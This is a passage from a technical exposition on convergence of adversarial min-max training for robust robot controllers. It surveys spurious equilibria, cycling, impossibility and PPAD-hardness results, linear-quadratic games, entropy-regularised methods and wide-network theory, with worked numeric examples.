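$$\begin{aligned}f={}&\tfrac54\bigl(x_1^2+2x_1y_1+\tfrac12y_1^2-\tfrac12x_2^2+2x_2y_2-y_2^2\bigr)(x_1-1)^2\\&+x_1^2\bigl[(x_1-1)^2+(x_2-1)^2-(y_1-1)^2-(y_2-1)^2\bigr].\end{aligned}$$

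The table lists its three critical points. The third column gives the highest cost an adversary can cause once the agent is frozen there.

| Critical point $(x_1,x_2,y_1,y_2)$ | Cost | Worst case for the frozen agent | Attracts training when |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0), spurious | 0 | unlimited | τ is between ½ and 2 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1), Nash | 0 | 0 | always |
| (−4.73, 0.28, −92.47, 0.53), Nash | about 17,600 | about 17,600 | always |

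The training cost is 0 at both the spurious point and the good equilibrium, so plotting it doesn't distinguish them. But if the agent is fixed at the spurious point, the cost is $\tfrac58y_1^2-\tfrac54y_2^2$, which the adversary can make arbitrarily large. The same is true of every agent with $x_1$ between about −3.8 and 0.44, and the spurious point lies well inside this range.

A ratio above 2 removes the trap but doesn't by itself determine which of the two equilibria a run reaches, if it reaches either. That depends on the run's starting point and step sizes. Under the local theorems, reaching either equilibrium counts as success, although the agent's worst-case cost is 0 at one and about 17,600 at the other.

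### Where a basin ends

A basin can also end at a cycle. For example, take

$$f=xy+\epsilon\bigl(h(x)-h(y)\bigr),\qquad h(z)=\tfrac12z^2-\tfrac5{12}z^4+\tfrac1{15}z^6,$$

where $x$ is the robot's lean, $y$ is the push and $\epsilon$ is small. The origin is a strict local Nash equilibrium and the only critical point. The term $xy$ makes the players rotate, and the rest slowly changes their distance $r$ from the origin. If both players learn at the same rate in very small steps, averaging over one lap gives

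$$\frac{dr}{dt}\approx-\epsilon\,r\,(1-r^2)\Bigl(1-\frac{r^2}{4}\Bigr),$$

where $t$ is the number of updates times the step size. Training that starts closer than about 1 spirals in to the equilibrium. Training that starts farther away ends up circling at a distance of about 2 and never gets there. With an adversary that learns four times as fast, the circle becomes an ellipse, but it still attracts training.

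*The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) gives a game with the same structure. It has a stable point near (0.08, 0.4), an unstable cycle around that point, and an attracting cycle further out. They call the stable point desirable and regret that existing algorithms are unlikely to find it. However, the point is spurious by the second-order test. The adversary's curvature there is about +0.37, so its push is the least damaging one nearby. Their point that an unstable cycle can shield a desirable solution still stands, because the game above shields a genuine equilibrium in the same way.

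### Cycles that attract training

In another of their examples, almost every run ends in a cycle. The cost is

$$f=xy+\epsilon\bigl(\tfrac12y^2-\tfrac14y^4\bigr).$$

The only critical point is the origin, where the adversary's push is again its least damaging. The players spiral outwards near the origin, because the $y^2$ term rewards larger pushes, and inwards far from it, because the $y^4$ term penalises them. In both cases they approach a loop that is close to the circle of radius $\sqrt{4/3}\approx1.15$ and has no critical point on it.

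The agent can do well in this game by staying upright at $x=0$. The worst pushes are then $1$ and $-1$, and each gives a cost of $\epsilon/4$. Gradient training misses this solution because it responds to one push at a time. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the worst-case cost is 0.0025 for the upright agent and about 4.3 if training stops when the lean is largest.

Methods designed to stop cycling may not help. Extragradient converges in the game $xy$, but even a tiny $\epsilon$ is enough to trap it in the loop if its steps shrink over time. A constant step larger than $\epsilon$ would give it enough damping to reach the origin. Hsieh and colleagues show that as the steps shrink, plain gradient descent-ascent, extragradient, optimistic updates and alternating updates all come to follow the same continuous-time path. A set that attracts this path therefore attracts all of these methods, with a probability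 as close to one as desired, if training starts nearby and the steps are small enough. This result applies to both good equilibria and useless cycles, so a proof of local convergence to an equilibrium doesn't show that training is more likely to end there than in a cycle.

In their simulations, the Adam optimiser and several methods that use second derivatives also failed on these two games. The time-averaged parameters can converge, but to a point that isn't critical. Hsieh and colleagues say it is an open question whether cycles like these occur in large-scale training.

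### Letcher's impossibility result

Could a cleverer update rule always converge? Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, proved that the answer is no for every algorithm that meets two mild conditions:

- It comes to rest only at critical points.
- With suitable settings, it almost never converges to a *strict maximum*, a critical point that both players could improve on by moving away in any direction.

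Letcher calls such algorithms *reasonable*. They may be deterministic or random and may use all past parameters, so the class includes far more than gradient methods.

The proof constructs a two-player game whose only critical point is a strict maximum. A reasonable algorithm won't converge to a maximum, so it must either cycle or diverge to infinity, where both players' losses become infinite. A single loss function that grows to infinity in every direction doesn't have this problem. It has a lowest point, and gradient descent with small enough steps converges to a critical point under mild conditions.

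Letcher's game isn't strictly zero-sum. Each player has a private loss as well as the zero-sum part, because in a zero-sum game one player's infinite loss is the other's infinite gain. For zero-sum games, Letcher uses

$$f=xy-\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12y^2+\tfrac14x^4-\tfrac14y^4.$$

The only critical point is again a strict maximum, at the origin, so no reasonable algorithm can converge here either. We need a separate proof to show whether an algorithm cycles or diverges to infinity. Letcher gives one for several existing methods, including extragradient, optimistic gradient descent and alternating updates. If the learning rates are small enough, then from almost every starting point the parameters stay bounded but never converge.

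For plain gradient descent-ascent, the proof takes only a few lines. With very small steps, the squared distance $r^2=x^2+y^2$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d(r^2)}{dt}=2\,(r^2-x^4-y^4).$$

Since $x^4+y^4$ is between $r^4/2$ and $r^4$, the distance $r$ grows whenever $r<1$ and shrinks whenever $r>\sqrt2$. Training therefore ends up in the ring between $r=1$ and $r=\sqrt2$, which contains no critical point.

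A game can have a good equilibrium that training almost never finds, even when a local convergence theorem holds for that equilibrium. Letcher constructs such games by changing the two-player game only inside a tiny disc around the origin, so that its one critical point becomes a strict local Nash equilibrium. For any reasonable algorithm and any fixed distribution of starting points over a bounded region, the disc can be made small enough that training misses the equilibrium with, say, 99.9 per cent probability.

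The usual convergence proof for a single loss doesn't carry over to these games. It relies on the loss falling at every update, so training can't return to where it was. Letcher proves that in these games, no continuous quantity falls at every update of a reasonable algorithm whose parameters stay bounded.

### How hard is a local equilibrium to find?

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, gave strong evidence that no other method, even one that searches instead of following gradients, can find critical points quickly in every case where they exist. They studied pairs $(\theta,\psi)$ at which neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by a permitted change of size at most $\delta$ while the other stays fixed.

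The result applies when $\delta$ is smaller than $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/L}$, where $L$ bounds how fast the gradients change. Over such a short distance, curvature can change the cost by at most $\tfrac12L\delta^2$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. Every exact critical point therefore counts as a solution, even a spurious one. This target is much weaker than a strict local minimax point, which makes the result more discouraging.

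At least one such pair always exists if the permitted parameters form a closed, bounded and convex set, but finding one is *PPAD-complete*. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution must exist but may be very hard to find. The standard example is a huge collection of one-way paths, with a rule that computes the next and previous junction from any junction. The searcher starts at one end of a path and has to find another end. One must exist, but walking to it could take exponentially many steps, and nobody knows a fast method that always works. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that a fast method for finding their equilibria would solve this problem too.

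They also proved, without relying on any unproved assumption about PPAD, that an algorithm that can only query the objective's value and gradient at chosen points may need a number of queries exponential in the number of parameters. For ordinary minimisation, gradient descent needs a number of queries roughly proportional to $L/\varepsilon$, however many parameters there are.

Their hard games had an unusual feature. The permitted parameters formed a region that tied the players together, so the agent's options depended on the adversary's current choice. Engineers normally limit each network's weights separately. Later papers strengthened the result:

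- *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) showed that the problem remains PPAD-hard for bilinear costs, the family that includes $xy$, if the two players face different constraints.
- Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, removed the tie between the players. The problem is PPAD-hard even when every parameter ranges freely between 0 and 1.

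The tie was hard to remove because earlier proofs needed the two players' parameters to stay close together. In a zero-sum game, rewarding one player for copying the other also rewards the other for moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead build a game from two PPAD-hard problems. At a local equilibrium, the parameters give a solution to one problem if they are close together where they shouldn't be, and to the other problem otherwise. Any fast algorithm for finding a local equilibrium would therefore solve a PPAD-hard problem.

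### What this means for one robot

These results concern the worst case over all smooth cost functions. Unless PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time, any proof that adversarial training converges quickly must use some special property of the task or the networks. Engineers therefore have reason to distrust any claim that an algorithm converges quickly from every start for arbitrary networks.

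The hardness theorems don't imply that training a particular walking robot is hard. The hard games encode logical circuits in their cost functions, and there is no obvious reason the physics of pushes and falls should do the same. The theorems also describe how the work grows as games get larger, so they don't estimate the work for a single game of fixed size, and a thousand successful training runs wouldn't contradict them. Some classes of games have enough structure for a proof of global convergence, but a neural policy's game may not belong to any of them.

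### Fixing the adversary's algorithm

Another response is to seek a weaker guarantee. Finding the worst possible disturbance is NP-hard in general, so no practical adversary does it. In *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, Fiez, Ratliff and colleagues (2022) therefore train the agent against the algorithm that the adversary actually runs.

Suppose that the adversary has $k$ algorithms. Each might take $T$ gradient ascent steps from a starting point that doesn't depend on the agent. Algorithm $i$ returns the disturbance parameters $\mathcal A_i(\theta)$, and the adversary uses whichever result is most damaging. The agent minimises

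$$g(\theta)=\max_{i\le k}\,f\bigl(\theta,\mathcal A_i(\theta)\bigr),$$

averaged over any randomness in the algorithms. The adversary is no longer a separate learner, since its response is a fixed function of $\theta$. The agent's gradient includes the effect of $\theta$ on this response, as the Stackelberg gradient does, but follows the steps the adversary really takes instead of assuming that it reaches a best response.

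If $f$ and the algorithms are smooth enough, stochastic gradient descent on $g$ makes steady progress on average and can't cycle. From any starting point, it finds an approximately stationary agent in a number of updates proportional to $1/\epsilon^4$, where $\epsilon$ is now the permitted size of the gradient of a smoothed version of $g$.

Letcher's zero-sum game shows both the strength and the weakness of this guarantee. If the adversary's only algorithm starts at $y=1$ and takes a single ascent step of 0.1, its push is $1+0.1x$. The agent then converges from any reasonable starting lean to $x\approx-1.27$, where its cost is about −1.03. But an adversary that pushes the other way can raise that cost to about 1.64, whereas the cost of an upright agent ($x=0$) would never exceed 0.25.

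If we add a second algorithm that starts at $y=-1$, the agent converges to $x=0$, which has the lowest possible worst-case cost. With two short attacks from well-chosen starting points, the agent solves a game in which gradient descent-ascent circles forever. For a robot, however, nobody has a list of all the attacks that matter.

Giving the adversary more steps makes it a stronger opponent but makes the guarantee much weaker. In general, the bound on how sharply the adversary's response can change with $\theta$ grows like $(1+\eta L)^T$, where $\eta$ is the adversary's step size. If $\eta L=0.1$ and every other constant is 1, the theorem's upper bound is about $1{,}900/\epsilon^4$ agent updates against a five-step adversary and about $3.5\times 10^8/\epsilon^4$ against a 40-step one. Training may need far fewer updates.

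The theorem also requires smooth second derivatives, so it doesn't strictly cover ReLU networks. In robot training, the adversary's steps are policy updates based on simulated walks, and differentiating through them would take a lot of computation and give noisy results. Fiez and colleagues tested the method only on simple examples and say it needs more work before it can handle large ones.

Even when all the conditions hold, the agent is protected only against the chosen algorithms, run from their set starting points for their set numbers of steps. The protection is also only local for the agent, because a stationary point of $g$ needn't be its minimum.

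### Greedy adversaries

Mangoubi and Vishnoi weaken the adversary differently in their *greedy adversarial equilibrium*. According to Fiez and colleagues, the adversary can change its parameters only along a path on which the cost keeps rising. The agent needs to reach an approximately stationary point of a smoothed version of the highest cost such a path can reach. Under Mangoubi and Vishnoi's conditions, this equilibrium always exists and an algorithm can find it in polynomial time. Letcher lists a 2020 version of their result, for zero-sum games whose cost and first three derivatives are bounded, as an exception to the usual lack of global guarantees.

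A greedy adversary can move far from its starting attack, unlike the adversary in a local minimax point, so the agent has to prepare for distant attacks that the adversary can reach through steadily more damaging ones. It need not prepare for an attack that the adversary can reach only by becoming less effective along the way. In Letcher's zero-sum game with the robot upright, an adversary that pushes right at $y=1$ would have to pass through weaker pushes to reach the equally damaging one at $y=-1$, so a greedy adversary never switches. Similarly, a robot trained against pushes to its torso could remain vulnerable to a trip at the ankle if every gradual change from one attack to the other makes the adversary less effective at some point.

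## In which problems can more than local convergence be proved?

According to Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues (2023) in *STay-ON-the-Ridge*, no gradient-descent method known at the time was guaranteed to reach even a local equilibrium in general. Stronger guarantees exist for special kinds of game. In games with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, training can converge from a starting point far from the equilibrium, and an engineer can check in advance whether the guarantee covers that starting point. Other results cover games small enough to store in a table and games whose cost is flat only at equilibria. A deep robot controller falls outside all of these classes.

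### A controller with one parameter

Suppose that a robot's lean $x$ changes at each step to

$$x'=x+u+w,$$

where $u$ is the agent's correction and $w$ is the adversary's push. The agent corrects a fixed fraction of the lean, $u=-kx$, so its policy has a single parameter, $k$. The robot starts at $x=1$, and the cost is the sum of $x^2+u^2-4w^2$ over all future steps. The last term is a penalty that discourages the adversary from pushing too hard.

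Without pushes, each step multiplies the lean by $1-k$, so the robot recovers for any $k$ between 0 and 2. That doesn't guarantee a bounded total cost when there is an adversary. At $k=0.5$, the adversary can push with $w=0.5x$, which exactly cancels the correction and keeps the lean constant. The agent's cost is then $1.25x^2$ per step and the adversary's is only $x^2$, so the adversary gains $0.25x^2$ at every step and the total grows without limit. At $k=0.6$, cancelling the correction takes a push of $0.6x$. The agent's cost is then $1.36x^2$ per step and the adversary's is $1.44x^2$, so the adversary loses $0.08x^2$ at every step. The adversary's best push is instead $0.4x$, and the total cost is 2.

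Control engineers summarise this with the *worst-case gain*, or $H_\infty$ norm. It is the largest possible ratio of the size of the robot's response (lean and correction together) to the size of the pushes, where size means the square root of the summed squares. For $k$ up to 1, the worst push is a steady one. A steady push $w$ holds the robot at a lean of $w/k$, so the gain is $\sqrt{1+k^2}/k$. With a penalty of $4w^2$, the adversary's problem has a finite value when the gain is below $\sqrt4=2$, but not when it is above.

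| $k$ | Cost without pushes | Worst-case gain | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 2.24 | unlimited |
| 0.6 | 1.62 | 1.94 | 2.00 |
| 0.758 | 1.67 | 1.66 | 1.76 |
| 1.21 | 2.58 | 1.99 | 2.98 |

The controller with the lowest worst-case cost has $k\approx0.758$. Without pushes, its cost is almost exactly the same as that of the controller with $k=0.5$, so an engineer who tested both only without pushes would have no reason to prefer it.

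### How alternating updates destabilise the robot

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, applied the 2017 alternating training method to linear systems with quadratic costs. They assumed exact gradients, which should make training easier, and still found two ways it can fail. Both failures also occur in the one-parameter robot.

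Start at $k=0.5$ and let the adversary learn a push $w=cx$ from $c=0$. While the robot is stable, the total cost is

$$\frac{1.25-4c^2}{1-(0.5+c)^2}.$$

This keeps increasing from $c=0$ to $c=0.5$, where the lean stops shrinking. Gradient ascent therefore moves the adversary to the edge of instability. A smaller step size only delays this. In a similar example, Zhang, Hu and Başar used a step size of $10^{-10}$, and the adversary still moved directly toward the unstable region.

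The other failure starts from a controller that passes the gain test. At $k=1.21$ the robot overcorrects, and the adversary's best reply is $w\approx-0.61x$. If we freeze this reply and let the agent improve, the agent's cost falls steadily as $k$ decreases from 1.21 to −0.61. There the agent pushes itself outwards just hard enough to cancel the adversary, so the lean never dies out. Each step adds $1.37x^2$ to the agent's cost, but the adversary's penalty subtracts $1.50x^2$, so the agent lowers its total cost by keeping the robot off balance. Zhang, Hu and Başar's second example also becomes unstable when the agent optimises for too long against a frozen best reply.

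These failures depend on the form of the game. Pinto and colleagues limited the adversary's force instead of penalising it. If a push can't exceed 1, the controller with $k=0.5$ keeps the lean within 2 whenever it starts there, and the agent has no penalty to exploit. The examples therefore show a risk of penalising the adversary more than they explain what went wrong in the 2017 experiments.

### A double loop that converges

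Zhang, Hu and Başar repair the method by training the adversary to its best reply before every single update of the agent. The agent follows a *natural policy gradient*, which rescales the ordinary gradient according to the states the system visits. For the one-parameter robot, the update is

$$k\leftarrow k-2\eta\bigl[(1+q)k-q\bigr],\qquad q=\frac{4P}{4-P},$$

where $P$ is the worst-case cost at the current $k$. At $k=0.6$ we have $P=2$ and $q=4$, and the theorem allows steps up to $\eta=0.1$. With this step, $k$ goes to 0.8, then 0.767, then 0.760, and approaches 0.758.

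The theorem holds for linear systems of any size. If the first controller's gain is below the limit, every later controller's gain is too, and the controllers converge to the one with the lowest worst-case cost. The error after $N$ agent updates is at most proportional to $1/N$, and the adversary's inner loop converges geometrically. The final controller is part of a Nash equilibrium and also withstands disturbances that aren't linear in the state.

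This guarantee is often called global, although it doesn't cover every start. At $k=0.5$, for example, the adversary's inner loop has no solution. But the set of good starts is large and explicit, so an engineer can calculate the gain of a proposed controller and know before training whether it will work. The local theorems for neural games provide no way to check a starting point.

If the gain is too high, one can reduce it first. Zhang, Hu and Başar do this by gradient descent on the gain, estimating the gradient by changing each entry of the controller slightly. For our robot, one step of size 0.05 from $k=0.5$ gives $k\approx0.68$ and a gain of 1.78, which is low enough for the theorem to apply. This worked in their simulations, but they leave proving a guarantee for it to future work.

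It may be unnecessary to solve the inner loop fully. In simulations, single alternating updates and even simultaneous updates with equal step sizes usually converged from starting points that passed the gain test. But some versions with several adversary steps per agent step failed from such points, and nobody had a theory to predict which ones would fail.

A walking robot doesn't satisfy the assumptions, because its dynamics change abruptly when a foot touches the ground. Near a steady stance, a linear model can still be useful if its errors are treated as part of the disturbance. But a neural network controller has no comparably simple formula for its worst-case gain, so we also can't check the starting point in the same way.

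### Other linear-quadratic games

In zero-sum linear quadratic games, the cost is neither convex in the agent's parameters nor concave in the adversary's. The games are still tractable because every critical point is a Nash equilibrium, so a method that finds a critical point has solved the game. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) proved this in *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games*, and also proved that three nested gradient methods converge. The methods' error shrinks slowly at first and geometrically near the equilibrium.

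Those methods project the parameters back into a permitted region after each update. Zhang, Hu and Başar consider this projection restrictive. They credit Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi's *Global convergence of policy gradient for sequential zero-sum linear quadratic dynamic games* (2019) with removing it independently of their own work.

These convergence guarantees depend on the game being zero-sum. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019) showed in *Policy-gradient algorithms have no guarantees of convergence in linear quadratic games* that they do not extend to general-sum games. Softening the adversary's objective, as Huang and colleagues do, makes the game general-sum, so the convergence theory no longer applies even if the robot's dynamics are perfectly linear.

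### Games small enough for a table

In a finite Markov game, a policy can be a table with a separate set of action probabilities for every state. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021) proved in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* that two players who each follow their own noisy policy gradient can find an equilibrium of such a game from any starting policies. The players don't need to see each other's actions and only have to agree on which of them learns slowly.

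The guarantee covers the slow player. If this is the agent, the theorem bounds the worst-case cost $\phi(\theta_i)$ of its policy in episode $i$, averaged over $N$ episodes:

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(\theta_i)\right]\le v+\epsilon,$$

where $v$ is the value of the game. So a policy picked at random from the run is nearly optimal on average, but the last one could be poor. There is no matching promise about the adversary, unless the players swap learning rates.

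The number of episodes is polynomial in $1/\epsilon$ and in the numbers of states and actions, but the learning rates are tiny. Ignoring constants, the agent's rate is $\epsilon^{10.5}$ and the adversary's is $\epsilon^6$. For $\epsilon=0.1$, these are about $3\times10^{-11}$ and $10^{-6}$, so the adversary's rate is about 30,000 times the agent's. The order of play is the same as in τ-GDA with a large ratio, but nobody would use rates this extreme in practice.

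The proof also requires the players to reach the states that best-response play visits. Its bound grows with a *mismatch coefficient*, which compares how often such play visits each state with how often training starts there. If a robot always starts from the same upright pose and its opponent can knock it into any other, the coefficient is infinite. Random starting poses would fix this in a small game, but a walking robot has a more basic problem because its states are continuous and no table can list them all.

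Methods that don't use gradients can also need the players to have unequal roles. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich recall a 1990 result by Condon on simple games in which only one player acts in each state. The players can cycle forever if both repeatedly switch to a best response, but they converge if one improves its policy step by step while the other best-responds.

### Making the last policy the good one

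An average over the run is awkward for anyone who wants to deploy the final policy. One remedy is to give both players a bonus for acting randomly, equal to a weight $\beta$ times the entropy of their action probabilities. Take the earlier driving game, in which two cars choose left or right and the driver's cost is 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. Let $x$ and $y$ be the amounts by which the two probabilities of going left exceed one half. Near the equilibrium, the cost with the bonus is approximately

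$$4xy+2\beta x^2-2\beta y^2,$$

apart from a constant. The product $4xy$ makes the players rotate, and the bonus supplies the damping.

Convergence is slow when the bonus is small. With plain simultaneous gradient steps of the best constant size, cutting the error by a factor of 1000 takes about 1,400 updates at $\beta=0.1$ and 138,000 at $\beta=0.01$. A larger bonus speeds up convergence but generally moves the solution away from the original game's equilibrium. With two actions, the bonus changes each player's objective by at most $0.69\beta$.

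Extragradient steps avoid most of the slowdown. In the same game with $\beta=0.01$ and a step size of 0.125, they need about 62 updates, and only slightly more with no bonus. The bonus makes it possible to prove convergence for more games. *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) reviews an earlier proof for a related method that required a unique equilibrium, and a later one that used entropy to remove this requirement. Cen and colleagues combined extragradient steps with the entropy bonus in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (2021). They proved that the last policies converge geometrically in one-step games with the bonus, and that the last policies in a Markov game reach an approximate Nash equilibrium.

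For the original game without a bonus, convergence is slower. *Near-Optimal Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov games* (2023) surveys the rates for two-player zero-sum Markov games. An early optimistic method had an error that shrank like $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, so reducing the error tenfold took about a hundred times as many rounds. The best result for the last policies is an error of about $1/T$.

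A Nash result covers both players, but some theorems in this area cover only one. *Provably Efficient Policy Optimization for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2021), for example, bounds only how one player's policy would do against its worst opponent, which is the half of a Nash result that a robot's designer cares about.

ISAACS also gives its networks an entropy bonus for random actions, but these proofs don't carry over. The bonus is strictly concave in the action probabilities, but it can be flat or convex in a network's weights.

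### Followers with their own goals

When the players' objectives aren't opposite, even tabular methods lose their global convergence guarantee, because the contraction argument for the zero-sum safety equation no longer works. If the follower has its own reward, a tiny change in its estimates can make it switch actions, and the leader's value may then jump.

Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, bound the error of a method that keeps a table of values for each player. After $k$ updates, the error in the leader's table is at most

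$$\frac{6}{1-\gamma}\gamma^k+\frac{3\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first term vanishes with more updates, but the second doesn't. $\epsilon$ has to cover, among other things, how much the leader could lose if the follower replied arbitrarily. Jeong and Lee prove only that $\epsilon=2/(1-\gamma)$ is always large enough. With their discount factor of 0.8, the second term is then 150, but no estimate in the method can be wrong by more than 10.

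The bound remains loose when $\epsilon$ is fitted to the game. Jeong and Lee's experiment has one state and two actions per player, and the assumption requires $\epsilon\ge0.5$ even at the exact solution. The bound's second term is then at least 7.5, although the leader's correct values are all between 2.2 and 2.9. The measured error did shrink geometrically in the experiment, but the theorem doesn't prove that the method converges, and Jeong and Lee acknowledge that such updates can end in a cycle.

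Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025), in *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, consider a leader who doesn't know the follower's reward and can only observe how the follower learns. The follower responds to the average of the leader's past actions. Their algorithm makes small changes to this average, notes where the follower switches actions, and moves to neighbouring regions where the leader does better. It finds a strategy that the leader can't improve by more than $\epsilon\delta$ with a change of size $\delta$.

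The number of rounds is polynomial in the number of actions but exponential in $1/(\epsilon\delta)$. Some exponential growth is unavoidable because the average over past rounds can move only by about $1/t$ at round $t$, so doubling the length of the game always allows roughly the same amount of movement. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues construct games in which the leader must follow a path of length about $1/\epsilon$, which takes at least $e^{C/\epsilon}$ rounds for some constant $C$.

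These games have finitely many actions and no changing state, so the theorem has little direct bearing on robots. But the slow follower resembles a familiar kind of adversary, one that learns from a replay buffer of all its past experience. Such an adversary also reacts to the agent's old behaviour, so the agent may need a very long time to elicit its response to a new policy.

### An adversary that can't get stuck

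Another way to get past local results is to assume that the adversary's task is easy. The *Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition* requires a number $\mu>0$ such that, for all parameters,

$$\lVert\nabla_\psi f(\theta,\psi)\rVert^2\ge2\mu\Bigl(\max_{\psi'}f(\theta,\psi')-f(\theta,\psi)\Bigr).$$

The bracketed term is how much the adversary could still gain. The more it could gain, the larger its gradient must be, so gradient ascent can stop only at a globally best attack, even if the cost is not concave in $\psi$.

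Without such a condition on the agent, Fiez, Ratliff and colleagues (2021) prove in *Global Convergence to Local Minmax Equilibrium in Classes of Nonconvex Zero-Sum Games* that τ-GDA with exact gradients and suitable learning rates converges to strict local minimax points from almost every starting point. Training cannot cycle because a quantity that combines the two players' progress falls throughout.

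"Global" describes the starting points here, and the destination can still be a bad local equilibrium. Consider

$$f=0.1(x-1)^2+\cos x-\tfrac12(y-x)^2.$$

The adversary's best reply is always $y=x$, and the PŁ condition holds with $\mu=1$. The agent has two strict local minimax points, one at $x\approx2.78$ with a worst-case cost of −0.62 and the other at $x\approx-2.40$ with a worst-case cost of 0.42. If the adversary is fast and starts near its best reply, an agent that starts with $x$ below about −0.25 ends at the worse point.

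There is also no proven rate for reaching the equilibrium. Fiez and colleagues show that both gradients fall below $\epsilon$ after a number of updates roughly proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, but a point with small gradients might be near a saddle that training has not yet escaped. For noisy gradients, they prove a slower rate of about $1/\epsilon^6$, and only if the cost is strongly concave in the adversary's parameters.

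Their treatment of the PŁ case seems to need an extra assumption. They say that the adversary's Hessian is invertible at every critical point of a PŁ game. But if $f=x^2-y_1^2$ and the adversary has a second parameter $y_2$ that does not affect $f$, the PŁ condition holds even though the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue and the game has no strict local minimax point. The result holds if the adversary's best replies are isolated. A ReLU adversary violates this assumption because of its rescaling symmetry, which also violated the assumptions of the local theorems.

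A deep adversary is unlikely to satisfy the PŁ condition, because it can get stuck at the weaker of two separate attacks. Limits on the force can violate the condition even when there is only one attack. Let the push be $\tanh v$, which stays between −1 and 1, with negative values pushing left, and suppose that the push adds $\tanh v$ to the cost. At $v=-5$, the adversary is pushing almost fully left, and reversing direction could raise the cost by nearly 2. But the slope of the cost with respect to $v$ is less than 0.0002 there and shrinks to zero as $v$ falls further, so no positive $\mu$ satisfies the condition.

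*Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods* (2019), which analyses several adversary steps per agent step, cites proofs that the condition holds for linear-quadratic control and for networks with far more weights than training examples. The second case raises the hope that very wide networks might also meet the condition in games.

### Very wide networks

If both players satisfy the PŁ condition, alternating gradient descent-ascent converges geometrically to a Nash equilibrium. *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games* (2026) also states that this equilibrium is unique. Only its objective value can be unique, however, because a parameter with no effect gives a whole line of equilibria. The PŁ condition allows such flat directions, which is an advantage for neural networks because different weights often produce the same policy.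 The paper also studies a weaker condition for games with any number of players, under which there may be several Nash equilibria and the speed of convergence varies from game to game.

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, derive the two-sided condition for wide networks instead of assuming it. The objective in their game is strongly convex in the agent's outputs and strongly concave in the adversary's, and a bilinear term, like $xy$, couples the players. The game would be easy if the players chose outputs directly, but it is difficult because they choose network weights.

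A game that is easy in the outputs is also easy in the weights as long as changing the weights can move the outputs in every direction. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis measure this by $\sigma_{\min}$, the smallest singular value of the derivative of a network's outputs with respect to its weights. The PŁ constant is the curvature of the game in the outputs times $\sigma_{\min}^2$. In the earlier game with $x=w^3$, the weight could get stuck at $w=0$ because the derivative $3w^2$ is zero there.

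The proof has three steps:

1. With random initial weights, a wide enough two-layer network almost certainly has $\sigma_{\min}$ well above zero.
2. It stays above zero inside a ball around those weights, because the derivative changes smoothly.
3. The total distance that training travels is less than the radius of the ball, so training never leaves the region where the PŁ condition holds.

Training therefore converges to a Nash equilibrium at a geometric rate, with high probability. The agent again has to learn more slowly than the adversary. The proof sets the adversary's learning rate to $18(L/\mu)^2$ times the agent's, where $L$ bounds how fast the gradients change and $\mu$ is now the adversary's PŁ constant. If $L/\mu$ is 10, the adversary learns 1,800 times as fast.

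Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis note that the conditions imply the random start is already "mildly close" to equilibrium. The result is in effect a local theorem plus a proof that random weights fall inside the basin of attraction. Ignoring constants and the output game's curvature, that proof requires networks of width $n^3/d$ for $n$ training examples with $d$ inputs each. Training on a thousand states of a robot with 36 state variables would need about 28 million hidden units per player, or a billion weights in the first layer alone. By comparison, the networks in the ISAACS car experiment had about 70,000 parameters.

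Besides the gap in width, the theorem is limited to networks with one hidden layer and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis identify depth as the main difference from practice. They list robust reinforcement learning among the applications, but their training examples are fixed in advance, and a robot's data change whenever its policy changes.

For a robot, the hardest assumption to defend is that the output game is convex in the robot's action. A car can often avoid an obstacle by steering left or right, but the average of the two steers it straight into the obstacle. The cost is therefore not convex in the steering angle, and making the network wider doesn't make it convex.

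## Does reaching a local equilibrium make a policy robust?

Current theory can guarantee at most that a deep robot controller converges to a local equilibrium, and that isn't enough to make the controller robust. Some agents trained for hundreds of millions of steps and did well against the opponents they had met, but then lost most of their games to new adversaries that had trained for a small fraction of that.

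### What a local equilibrium leaves open

A robust policy keeps its cost low under every disturbance that it could plausibly meet. An agent at a local equilibrium can fall short of this in several ways:

- A much more damaging attack may exist far from the adversary's current weights.
- The adversary's network or force limit may exclude disturbances that occur in reality.
- The equilibrium may be a poor one, so that a different agent would have a much lower worst-case cost.

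In the earlier game $0.2xy-\cos y$, training can end at a local Nash equilibrium with the agent at its limit, $x=-1$. The agent's loss there is 0.39, but an attack far from the equilibrium one would raise it to 1.65.

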